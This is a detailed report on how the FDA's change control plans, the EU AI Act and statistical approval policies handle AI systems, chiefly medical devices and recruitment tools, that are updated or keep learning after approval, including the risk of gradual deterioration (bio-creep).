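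Changes may also differ between sites. The maker must describe the local conditions that justify a change, and the labelling must reflect the version each site uses. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the result only at the sites where it applies. Hatherley and Sparrow were worried about this variation between copies. The FDA addresses it by approving the method by which copies may diverge, without examining each copy.

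Public evidence suggests that makers update authorised devices through controlled releases, and there is little sign that any device yet learns continuously in service. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described FDA-authorised models as "locked" after approval. At the FDA's webinar in January 2025, an official confirmed that the guidance applied to continuously learning devices, but neither he nor his colleagues named one that the agency had authorised. In all six of the guidance's examples, the maker tests a particular change before releasing it. There could still be an exception among the many devices on the market.

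### What users learn, and what happens if the maker departs from the plan

The FDA wants the labelling to state that a device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may alter its performance, its inputs or the way they should use it. After a change, the maker should update the labelling to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The labelling should not list changes the maker has yet to make, because users might think the device already has them. The public summary of the FDA's decision should cover the planned changes, the tests and the performance required, though the maker can keep trade secrets out of it.

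Most of this is only recommended. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update or opt out of the update, but it does not require either. A hospital could therefore learn of a change only after its staff had started relying on the new version.

A maker does not have to use its plan, and it can file a new submission for a change the plan covers. But it will probably need a new submission before making a planned change without following the protocol. In the ventilator example, the maker must file because it could not use the reference standard it had promised, even though the change was on the list. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally legally "adulterated and misbranded". Selling it is prohibited, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court for an injunction.

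The FDA can enforce any of this only if it finds out about the breach. The maker decides whether a change is consistent with the plan and keeps the evidence in its own files. If it later files a submission for another change, it should summarise the updates made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Inspections and incident reports are therefore as important for devices with plans as they were for iRhythm's monitor, and perhaps more so, because the maker may change the device more often.

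### How often makers update their devices

The best evidence on updates predates the final guidance. Wu and colleagues reviewed 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023 and grouped them into 416 distinct AI devices. They found that 101 of these had been updated at least once, at a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation. Makers reported retraining on new data for only six. The public files for those six contained few details, and only three gave any indication of how much data the maker had added.

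The most common change to the models by far was a new prediction task, reported for 55 devices. For example, one product that detected wrist fractures later covered ankles, elbows and other parts of the body. A PCCP would usually not cover this kind of change, because the new task takes the device beyond its reviewed use. PCCPs therefore make it easier to make changes that makers had rarely made.

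Whether retraining now becomes more common depends on why it was rare. If the main obstacle was the cost of filing, a plan should help a good deal. Wu and colleagues suspect that money was also involved, because a new feature can attract customers more easily than a better version of an old one. They also mention the cost of new data and computing, which a plan does not reduce. Their figures may understate the amount of retraining. Makers of another 22 devices reported changes to the model without explaining them, and any change that a maker considered too small to file would not appear in the figures.

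An experiment by the same researchers shows why retraining needs careful testing. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three American hospital centres, then retrained each model on 5,000 images from one of the others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). On average, retraining raised the AUC by 0.075 at the new hospital but lowered it by 0.176 at the original one. One model, first trained on images from the National Institutes of Health, improved from 0.645 to 0.883 at a Boston hospital but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at the NIH.

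This was a simple form of retraining. It didn't use the techniques that González and colleagues describe for preserving what a model has already learned, such as mixing some of the old cases in with the new, which might have prevented much of the loss. Still, the result shows that the details of a plan matter a great deal. The update would have been a large improvement at the Boston hospital, but would have harmed patients elsewhere if it had been sent to every site. A protocol that tested the new version only on Boston's patients would have missed the problem.

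The number of makers with plans is harder to establish. The FDA wrote in December 2024 that it had reviewed submissions containing plans, mostly for machine learning devices, but it gave no total. By June 2025 a conference panel had discussed trends in devices authorised with plans and the growing adoption of such plans abroad, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025).

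A count of plans would not show whether makers were using them. Wu and colleagues could count updates because each one in their data had produced a new authorisation. Updates made under a plan don't need one, so repeating the study would miss the updates that plans are meant to encourage. Researchers would have to look for these updates in revised labelling and version histories, which would be much easier if the FDA published a list of them.

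### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan covers only the changes that its maker can foresee, so that the FDA has specific changes to review. The FDA can judge a proposed round of retraining because it knows what data the maker will use, how the maker will test the result and what would count as failure. If it authorised whatever the system learned next, it would have no particular change to review and would have to trust the maker. People value this technology for finding patterns they had not expected, and the maker can still bring an unforeseen change, such as the monitor's new ability to predict instability, to the FDA in a new submission.

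That is a good answer when the change itself is unforeseen, but it is less convincing when a planned change has an unexpected effect, as in the X-ray experiment. González and colleagues point out that the rules do not define what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. A new version may be better for most patients and worse for a few, or it may find more disease while raising more false alarms. González and colleagues want makers to decide before approval how to weigh such results. The FDA expects a plan to include acceptance criteria and to consider high-risk subgroups, but it leaves the maker to propose the trade-off. Reviewers can catch only the omissions they think of.

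The limit also doesn't address unforeseen changes outside the device. A plan can list drift as a trigger for retraining, but somebody has to detect it first. The FDA anticipates that makers will monitor safety and performance as they make changes, but its final guidance replaced a recommendation for "real-world monitoring" with one for postmarket surveillance plans that "may include" such monitoring. Baumhardt interprets this as a move towards a more formal system. The new wording also lets a maker argue that its device needs no real-world monitoring, since the FDA suggests that makers without a plan for it explain why it is unnecessary. Such a maker could have permission to retrain a failing model but no reliable way to detect the failure.

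## How does the EU AI Act treat high-risk systems that continue to learn?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also lets a maker plan changes in advance. The provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name) describes the expected changes in the documents for its conformity assessment, not in a separate plan for a regulator to authorise. If a later change matches that description, the provider does not have to repeat the assessment.

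The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because they are products that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because their uses are listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

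None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. The changed system counts as new and needs a new assessment.

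The meaning of "affect" is unclear here. It could mean that the system no longer complies (the narrow reading), or only that it complies to a different degree (the broad reading). Suppose an update lowers a system's accuracy from 92% to 90%, and 90% is still adequate. This is a routine update on the narrow reading but a substantial modification on the broad one. An update that raises accuracy to 94% might also be a substantial modification on the broad reading. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the broad reading. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

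The Act takes the idea of substantial modification from older product law, which supports a narrower reading. The Commission explains the idea in a general handbook called the Blue Guide. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), condenses the handbook into a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and new protective measures are needed. Under this rule, an update that only improved accuracy would not be substantial. The Blue Guide also says that the maker need not repeat tests on parts of the product that the change does not affect, so a new assessment can be much smaller than the first.

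CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples showing which changes to an AI system require a new assessment. It suggests including new functions that add risk, and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. Such changes can happen without retraining, for instance when someone replaces a safety filter or changes how people supervise the system. The paper warns against a definition so broad that it discourages improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, and all would benefit from a narrow definition. But the concern is reasonable, because some providers would leave inferior versions in use if every improvement required a new assessment.

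### The exemption for planned learning

Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the changes during the initial assessment.

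Suppose a recruitment tool adjusts its rankings every week based on recruiters' feedback. Its provider might specify which parts of the model can change, the minimum accuracy on a fixed test, and the maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. Learning within those limits would be exempt, but the exemption would probably no longer apply if the gap exceeded its limit. The Act does not require these limits, but without something like them it is hard to see how a provider could assess changes that have not yet happened.

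It is less clear whether the exemption covers retraining by the provider's engineers. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a system that updates itself. A provider that releases a retrained model every three months is selling a locked system that it replaces regularly. It may have to rely instead on Article 3(23), which excludes foreseen or planned changes to any high-risk system. That article does not mention limits or technical documentation, so a provider could argue that a general forecast of retraining is enough. That reading seems too generous, because a provider can hardly have planned for retraining if the assessment ignored its effects.

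The provider also chooses how much to include in the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more at first but allows more changes later, while a narrow one leaves more of the later work to whoever changes the system, possibly a customer.

### Duties while the system is in use

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Providers must also deal with any of these feedback loops that remain.

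Suppose a recruitment tool receives 1,000 applications from each of two equally qualified groups. Because of a quirk in its training data, it shortlists 120 people from one group and 80 from the other. If the tool then learns from its own shortlists, it will learn to score applicants as if the groups really differed. Rejected applicants never get to show that they could have done the job, so the new data contain little that would correct the error. As one remedy, recruiters could assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's scores, and the provider could train the next version on their judgements.

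A company may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find such a bias. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, but did not oblige them to look for bias.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. This is stricter than the FDA's approach to change plans, which lets a maker argue that its device needs no real-world monitoring.

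The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance that includes a voluntary template. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. This change lets providers fit the plan to their own organisations but may make plans harder to compare. The Act itself does not specify how often a provider must measure performance or on how many cases.

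Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occur. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but less time for deaths and some other cases. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries.

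Unlawful discrimination by a recruitment tool could be a serious incident, but detecting it would require comparing many decisions, so the duty to report serious incidents depends on the duty to monitor the system. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. Continued learning makes the investigation harder. A system that updates itself every night may already have changed by the time anyone complains, so the provider needs to save earlier versions.

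### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer or anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The same applies to anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. The new provider must make sure that the system meets the requirements and carry out a conformity assessment.

Because a customer may know little about how the system works, the Omnibus spells out the help that the original provider must give where relevant: adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaches these duties may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. An original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must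 not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception seems meant for general-purpose systems, and it is hard to see how it could help a provider whose system is already high-risk.

The legal position is less clear when nobody makes a definite change to a system. A company might give all its staff a general-purpose AI assistant, which some people in human resources then use to summarise CVs and compare candidates. CERRE points out that the assistant has no initial assessment for a high-risk use, so there is no baseline for judging a modification. If the assistant can also plan tasks and use tools by itself, it may begin to screen candidates as part of a larger task without its developer or the employer having chosen that purpose, whereas Article 25 is based on the assumption that somebody decides what a system is for.

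### A recruitment tool that changes

CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Its vendor has assessed the tool only for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The tool has a new purpose, and nobody has assessed it with the new data or the new feature. The retailer would become the provider. (If the feature tried to infer applicants' emotions, it might also break the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.)

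The paper then varies the example in four ways, and the answers become less certain.

**The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.** It adds no new data or features, and the tool still ranks outside applicants, a use listed in Annex III. CERRE considers it unclear whether an expansion within a single listed use is a substantial modification. But the vendor assessed the tool against a profile for entry-level shop jobs. Using it to choose accountants or regional managers looks like a different intended purpose, because different skills predict success in those jobs. Extending it from shop assistants to warehouse staff would be harder to classify. The vendor could have avoided the question by assessing the tool for a wider range of jobs at the start.

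**The retailer retrains the tool on the past twelve months of applications.** The new data are of the same kind as the old, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor's assessment covered annual retraining and set limits on such shifts, this looks like a planned change. If it did not, the answer depends on how large the shifts are, which the retailer would need to measure, and on what "affect" compliance means. Retraining may also create the feedback loop described above, since the tool's earlier decisions helped determine whom the retailer hired.

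The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through settings that the vendor supplied, without changing the code or the training data. The vendor presumably expects customers to use these settings, but it may not have tested every combination. Lowering the cut-off gives more applicants a chance and seems fairly harmless, but giving more weight to unbroken employment could disadvantage people who have taken time off to care for children. The best test may be whether the vendor assessed the range of settings that the retailer used, and a sensible vendor would block any settings outside the range it assessed.

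**The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.** In the example, the replacement significantly affects the tool's accuracy. This looks like a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it. Covering it would be difficult because the new model might not have existed yet. The vendor could set tests in advance that any new model must pass, but a promise to use the supplier's latest version would not be enough. The exemption for systems that continue to learn also seems a poor fit, because the change comes from replacing the old model rather than from its learning.

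If the vendor relies on another company's model, the amended Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, access and help the vendor needs to comply. It does not expressly require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so the vendor should include a notice requirement in the contract.

A cautious provider might first try the new model on a few real applicants. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a trial counts as research on a new version or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets out a separate procedure for those tests, which requires a testing plan, registration and the consent of the people involved. However, that procedure applies before a system goes on the market, and this tool is already on sale. If even a small trial required a new conformity assessment,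 providers would have less reason to release updates gradually.

### Four linked hospital systems

The rules are harder to apply when one system relies on another. In CERRE's second example, a hospital has bought four AI systems from different vendors and linked them:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death within 30 days of an operation, and of major complications.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
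- System C monitors patients on the ward after surgery. It gives alerts sooner for those whom System A rated as high-risk, and later for the others so that staff get fewer false alarms.
- System D uses System C's predictions to help allocate beds and decide who can go home.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had described this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

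Suppose System C gives early alerts for patients whose risk of death is above 5%. (The figures are invented.) The update to System A lowered its estimate of an 82-year-old woman's risk from 7% to 4%. The new estimate may be better, but System C will now wait longer before it alerts the nurses. Its vendor tested the later alerts on patients whom the old System A rated as low-risk, and few of them were like her. System C may now miss more emergencies even though nobody has changed it. If it misses more, System D may also send patients home too soon.

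It is hard to say who has modified what. System A works better than before, and Systems B, C and D are unchanged since their vendors assessed them. The hospital chose to connect the systems, but it did so before the update. CERRE concludes that the risk of the combined system can change even if no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

Article 72 helps a little, because it requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But System A's vendor may not know that System C uses its scores, and System C's vendor may not know that the scores have changed. The Act has few rules on how these vendors should notify one another. The hospital knows how the systems are connected, so it is probably best placed to prevent the problem. It could keep sending System C scores from the old version of System A until System C's vendor has tested it with the new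 ones, but it would need advance notice of the update and a copy of the old version.

### Comparison with the FDA's change plans

González and colleagues emphasise the similarities between the two approaches, but the checks on planned updates differ a good deal.

| | FDA change plan | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan? | The FDA, before it authorises the device | The provider itself for most uses in Annex III; a notified body for many medical devices and some biometric systems |
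| How detailed must it be? | The FDA recommends a list of specific changes, a test protocol with acceptance criteria, and an impact assessment | The Act requires a detailed description of the changes and of the means of keeping the system compliant |
| Who decides whether a later change fits? | The maker | Usually the provider |
| What happens outside the plan? | The maker usually needs a new FDA submission if the change is significant | The provider needs a new conformity assessment if the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |

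An EU provider could write a description as thorough as an FDA plan, but the Act does not require it to name a statistical test or explain what it will do if a new version fails. Technical standards may eventually add such details.

If a change falls outside the plan, an American maker has to file with a regulator and wait, while the vendor of a recruitment tool in Europe repeats its own assessment, which is usually quicker and cheaper. The European vendor therefore has less reason to pretend that the change was part of the original plan, but the new assessment also provides less protection because the vendor carries it out itself.

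According to González and colleagues, both approaches allow slight changes in use, such as adding a new group of patients. This may overstate the EU exemption, because Article 43(4) covers planned changes to a system and its performance but does not mention changes to its intended purpose.

### Providers that assess themselves

Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. Providers of the other listed systems, including tools for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, assess their own systems. They sign a declaration that the system complies and register it in an EU database.

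There are good practical reasons to let providers assess their own systems. A provider knows its system better than an outsider does, and it can assess an update without waiting for an outside assessor. The shortage of notified bodies for medical devices shows how long that wait can be, and the European Union gave delays in setting up assessment arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Act's recitals also note that existing certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, whereas a hiring tool poses different risks. A provider that does an inadequate assessment may later face an investigation and a fine.

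The objection is that the provider writes the description of future changes, decides whether it is adequate, and later judges whether each update fits it. iRhythm likewise judged the change to its own heart monitor's algorithm, and the FDA objected only years later. Under an FDA change plan, an outsider at least reads the plan once. For most Annex III systems, an authority may never see the description unless it has a reason to ask. Complaints are unlikely to give it many reasons, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how the tool ranked other people.

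A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system expires after at most four years, but a provider's own assessment has no fixed expiry date. A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The provider must then document this conclusion and register the system. According to the Legal 500, this exception never applies to systems that profile people, so most tools that rank job applicants should not qualify for it.

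Self-assessment is easiest to justify for individual updates, which may be frequent and easy to reverse. It is harder to justify for the initial description of future changes, because all the later exemptions depend on that description and an outside body could review it once, with much less work than reviewing every update.

### After the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for planned learning. It also did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. In practice, their duties do not apply yet either, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are not yet in application.

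A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This creates a problem for older systems that continue to learn, because their providers had no initial assessment under the Act in which to plan for the learning. A provider might stop updating such a system to stay outside the rules, and its performance could then decline as conditions change.

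From 2 August 2028, high-risk AI medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and the medical device rules, although a single conformity assessment will cover both. Machinery makers, by contrast, won an exemption from most of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission will instead write similar requirements into machinery law. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can carry out the combined assessment for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus created a separate designation code for AI systems that "learn from their environment", so a notified body will need to show that it is competent to assess them.

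The overlap may still shrink, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law provides equal protection and some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. This power covers the Article 15 rule on feedback loops, but not the exemption for planned learning or the duties to monitor systems and report incidents.

The Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE described in June 2026 as still to come. Related guidelines, on which systems are high-risk, are also late but further along. According to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission released a draft on 19 May 2026 after missing a February deadline. The Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not adopted the final version.

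Until the guidelines on substantial modification appear, a provider has to judge for itself how much retraining it can plan in advance and how large an unplanned change can be. It also has no guidance on a series of small updates that may each be too minor to count as a substantial modification but together produce a very different system. CERRE suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on the combined effect of such updates, but acknowledges that this would add to providers' costs.

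## Can a rule for approving updates prevent gradual deterioration?

A series of small updates can make a system much worse even if each one passes a reasonable test. Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI. A company can sometimes win approval by showing that its new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each later company compares its drug with the one approved just before it, each drug can be a little worse than the last. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Software is more exposed to it than drugs because a maker can release a new version every month at little cost.

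In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether an automatic rule could approve good updates without allowing gradual deterioration. They had in mind the FDA's 2019 proposal for change plans. Because a maker may unintentionally propose bad updates, for instance by simplifying a model to need fewer measurements or fitting it too closely to its training data, they allowed the maker to propose any update.

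### What counts as an acceptable update

Suppose a regulator judges a diagnostic system on its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update is acceptable if the new version is no more than a margin ε worse on every measure and better on at least one. In symbols, if *m*ₖ(*f*) is the performance of version *f* on measure *k*, replacing *f* with *f′* is acceptable when:

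*m*ₖ(*f′*) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − ε for every *k*, and *m*ₖ(*f′*) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one *k*

The margin is there because a gain on one measure often costs something on the other.

The definition refers to true performance, but the maker has only estimates from a limited number of patients. Feng and colleagues therefore treated each approval as a hypothesis test. The maker assumes that the update is unacceptable and approves it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. At the usual 5% level, a bad update has at most a one in 20 chance of passing. That is tolerable for a single update, but if a maker proposes 20 bad updates that each have that chance, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. Classical corrections for repeated testing assume that all the results are available at once, which is impossible when next year's update does not exist yet. *Online multiple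 hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews the methods that statisticians have developed over about 15 years for tests that arrive one at a time.

Even perfect tests would not prevent bio-creep, though, because it can happen without a single mistaken approval.

### Twenty acceptable steps downwards

Feng and colleagues constructed a sequence of updates that shows this. With a margin of five percentage points, each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns. If the original version scores 90% on both, the sequence runs as follows:

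| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| Update 3 | 86.25% | 90% |
| Update 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Update 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each version is acceptable compared with the one before it. But every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so after 20 updates both have fallen by 12.5 points. Among 1,000 sick patients, the system would miss 225 instead of 100.

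Comparing each version with the original would stop this sequence at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. Even a looser rule that required only non-inferiority to the original would stop it at the seventh update, where sensitivity drops to 83.75%.

The original becomes an outdated benchmark as the system improves. Suppose good updates have raised both sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 96%. A new version with 91% sensitivity and 86% specificity would still be acceptable compared with the original, so it could replace a much better system.

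Comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, as the FDA recommends, would prevent the sudden drop but not a slow one. The same alternating sequence would lower both measures from 96% to 91% after eight updates, and every update would pass both comparisons.

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, uses a different reference point, the last registered version. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a maker that retrains a model on new data must file again if the difference in performance from that version is statistically significant. Otherwise it can manage the change itself. Minor updates cannot move the reference point, which helps protect against bio-creep. However, failing to find a significant difference does not show that the new version is no worse. If a maker tested each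 version on a separate group of 200 sick patients, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would not be significant. A small test therefore makes it easier to classify a harmful update as minor. The rule also requires a new submission when the significant difference is an improvement.

### A budget for mistakes

Feng and colleagues designed two policies to control both mistaken approvals and accumulated small losses. One of them, aACP-BAC (an automatic algorithmic change protocol that limits the "bad approval count"), requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. If no test gives a wrong result, neither measure can fall more than five points below the best level that any approved version has reached.

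When the maker proposes a version, it collects new cases and compares the version with the oldest approved one, then with the next oldest, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It also compares the version with other candidates that might be approved in the meantime. The maker can check the results several times as cases arrive, up to a maximum waiting time, using thresholds that account for the repeated checks.

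Making many comparisons does not increase the risk of a mistaken approval. A bad version is approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, and the number of later comparisons does not affect the probability of that error.

More proposals increase the risk, so each one uses up part of a budget, α, which caps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 and the window covered 16 steps, the current one and the previous 15. A maker that proposed a version at every step and spread the budget evenly could allow each version a 1.25% chance of mistaken approval instead of the usual 5%. Once a test drops out of the window, the maker gets that part of the budget back.

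Without this recovery, the budget would eventually run so low that even good updates would rarely pass. But recovery also weakens the guarantee, because the policy permits an average of about one bad approval every 80 steps, or one every six or seven years for a system updated monthly.

The other policy, aACP-BABR, lets the maker earn extra budget through real improvements. A version becomes a "benchmark" if tests show that it is at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, so two new benchmarks within the window would raise the budget from 0.2 to 0.6. It also sets a separate limit on false benchmarks. Feng and colleagues based the reward on benchmarks rather than ordinary approvals because a maker could accumulate approvals by switching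 back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other.

### How the policies performed

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times, using sensitivity and specificity as the measures and a margin of five points. The table shows the largest average number of bad approvals in any window. For both controlled policies, the limit on the relevant error rate was 0.2.

| Policy | Versions get steadily worse | Versions improve, then fall and rise | Model trains on more data | Each version is much better |
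|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 15.00 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Test against the last version | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Test against the original | 0.06 | 6.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| aACP-BAC | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| aACP-BABR | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The simulation of steady decline used the alternating updates described above and ran for 200 steps. The maker received 200 new cases at the first step and ten more at each later one, and could wait up to five steps for a decision. When updates were tested against the last version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Under the controlled policies, they ended at about 78%. The decline was slower than in the worked example because most proposals failed, since a gain of 1.25 points is hard to prove.

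When versions improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved for another 85, testing against the original did relatively poorly. It approved an average of 43 versions and ended at 75% on both measures. The controlled policies approved about three versions and ended at 80%. Testing against the last version did well in this scenario, also ending at 80%. Never updating did worst, ending at 70%.

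The controlled policies were slower to approve good updates. In the simulation where the model trained on a growing dataset, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the 40 steps under aACP-BAC and 92.2% when the maker approved everything. That loss seems substantial, although Feng and colleagues concluded that the policies controlled deterioration without large sacrifices. Most of the loss came from requiring any test at all, since testing against the last version averaged only 84.0%. By the end, all the updating policies had reached about 95%. When each proposal was four points better than the current version, aACP-BAC averaged 75.3% on both measures over 20 steps, compared with 77.0% for testing against the last version and 79.0% for approving everything.

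The choice of policy therefore depends partly on how good the maker's updates are likely to be, which a regulator may not know in advance. Strict control protects against deterioration with little lost benefit when updates are unreliable, but it delays valuable improvements when they are good.

### When the patients change

All these results assume that there is no drift, so that a test on this month's cases predicts next month's performance.

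Changes in the patient population do little damage if they affect all versions in much the same way, because the better version stays better. Feng and colleagues simulated 100 steps in which performance rose and fell but each new version stayed worse than the current one. aACP-BAC had an error rate of 0.02, the same as with a stable patient population.

They then changed the timing so that a version that was worse on average could look better for a while. The policy approved some of these versions while they looked better, and final sensitivity averaged 63%, compared with 77% for a system that never changed. The researchers did not give an error rate for this case, because an approval that looks bad at one step may look good at the next. They recommended checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using either policy.

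They also suggested that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between. This resembles the periodic check that CERRE proposed for AI systems in Europe. Such reviews would help with slow changes, but a sudden change could do harm for many months before the next review.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), a follow-up, replaced the limit on bad approvals with a limit on average loss. The system may abstain from a prediction, for example by referring the patient to a doctor, which counts as a known loss δ. The expected loss, averaged over the full time span, stays at or below δ + ε whatever updates the maker proposes. This holds even if patients change in response to the system, as long as the change from one period to the next stays within a known limit.

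The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always abstaining. After each batch of cases, it gives more weight to the strategies with lower losses. If every version of the model is doing badly, abstaining gains weight, which makes the guarantee possible.

In four simulations, a version of Feng's method with 12 strategies did as well as or better than the best of four fixed strategies. Feng also tried the method on records from more than 40,000 intensive care patients, retraining a model every three months to predict deaths in hospital. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years, while the method kept the average at about 0.08. Blind approval did slightly better, at 0.075, though nobody could have known beforehand that it would be safe. The dates in the records had been blurred to protect privacy, which probably made the changes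 over time look milder than they were. In a second test, on Yelp reviews with exact dates, a locked model's error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Repeated testing worked best there, and Feng's method came close.

The guarantee allows much worse performance than these results show. In the simulations, Feng set δ equal to the original model's loss and ε to 60% of that, so the average loss could have been 60% above the original's without breaking the guarantee. A limit on the average also allows bad months if good ones offset them. Because the limit is fixed, a system that has improved can get worse again, as it can under a rule that compares new versions only with the original.

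### Separating a better model from easier patients

If the old version scored 0.6 on last year's patients and the new one scores 0.8 on this year's, the model may have improved, or this year's patients may simply be easier to diagnose. In Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, researchers at the FDA propose three measurements to tell these apart:

- **Learning** is the new version's score on the new data minus the old version's score on the same data.
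- **Potential** is the old version's score on the old data minus its score on the new data. It shows how much harder the new cases are.
- **Retention** is a weighted average of the new version's scores on earlier test sets, with recent sets counting most.

The observed change in performance equals learning minus potential. In the example, if the old version would also have scored 0.8 on this year's patients, learning is zero because the update did not improve performance on them.

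The researchers tested the measurements on chest X-ray models while gradually changing the mix of images. In one experiment they froze all but the last layer of the model to limit how much it could adapt. Its performance fell over four updates, but retention stayed fairly stable and learning never reached potential. The model was therefore failing to adapt to the new images and had not forgotten the old ones. Low retention would have revealed the opposite problem in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, whose retrained models did better at a new hospital and worse at the original one.

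These measurements help explain a change, but Burgon and colleagues do not say how much retention a maker may give up for a given amount of learning, so a regulator would still have to set that limit.

### Measures of risk and regret

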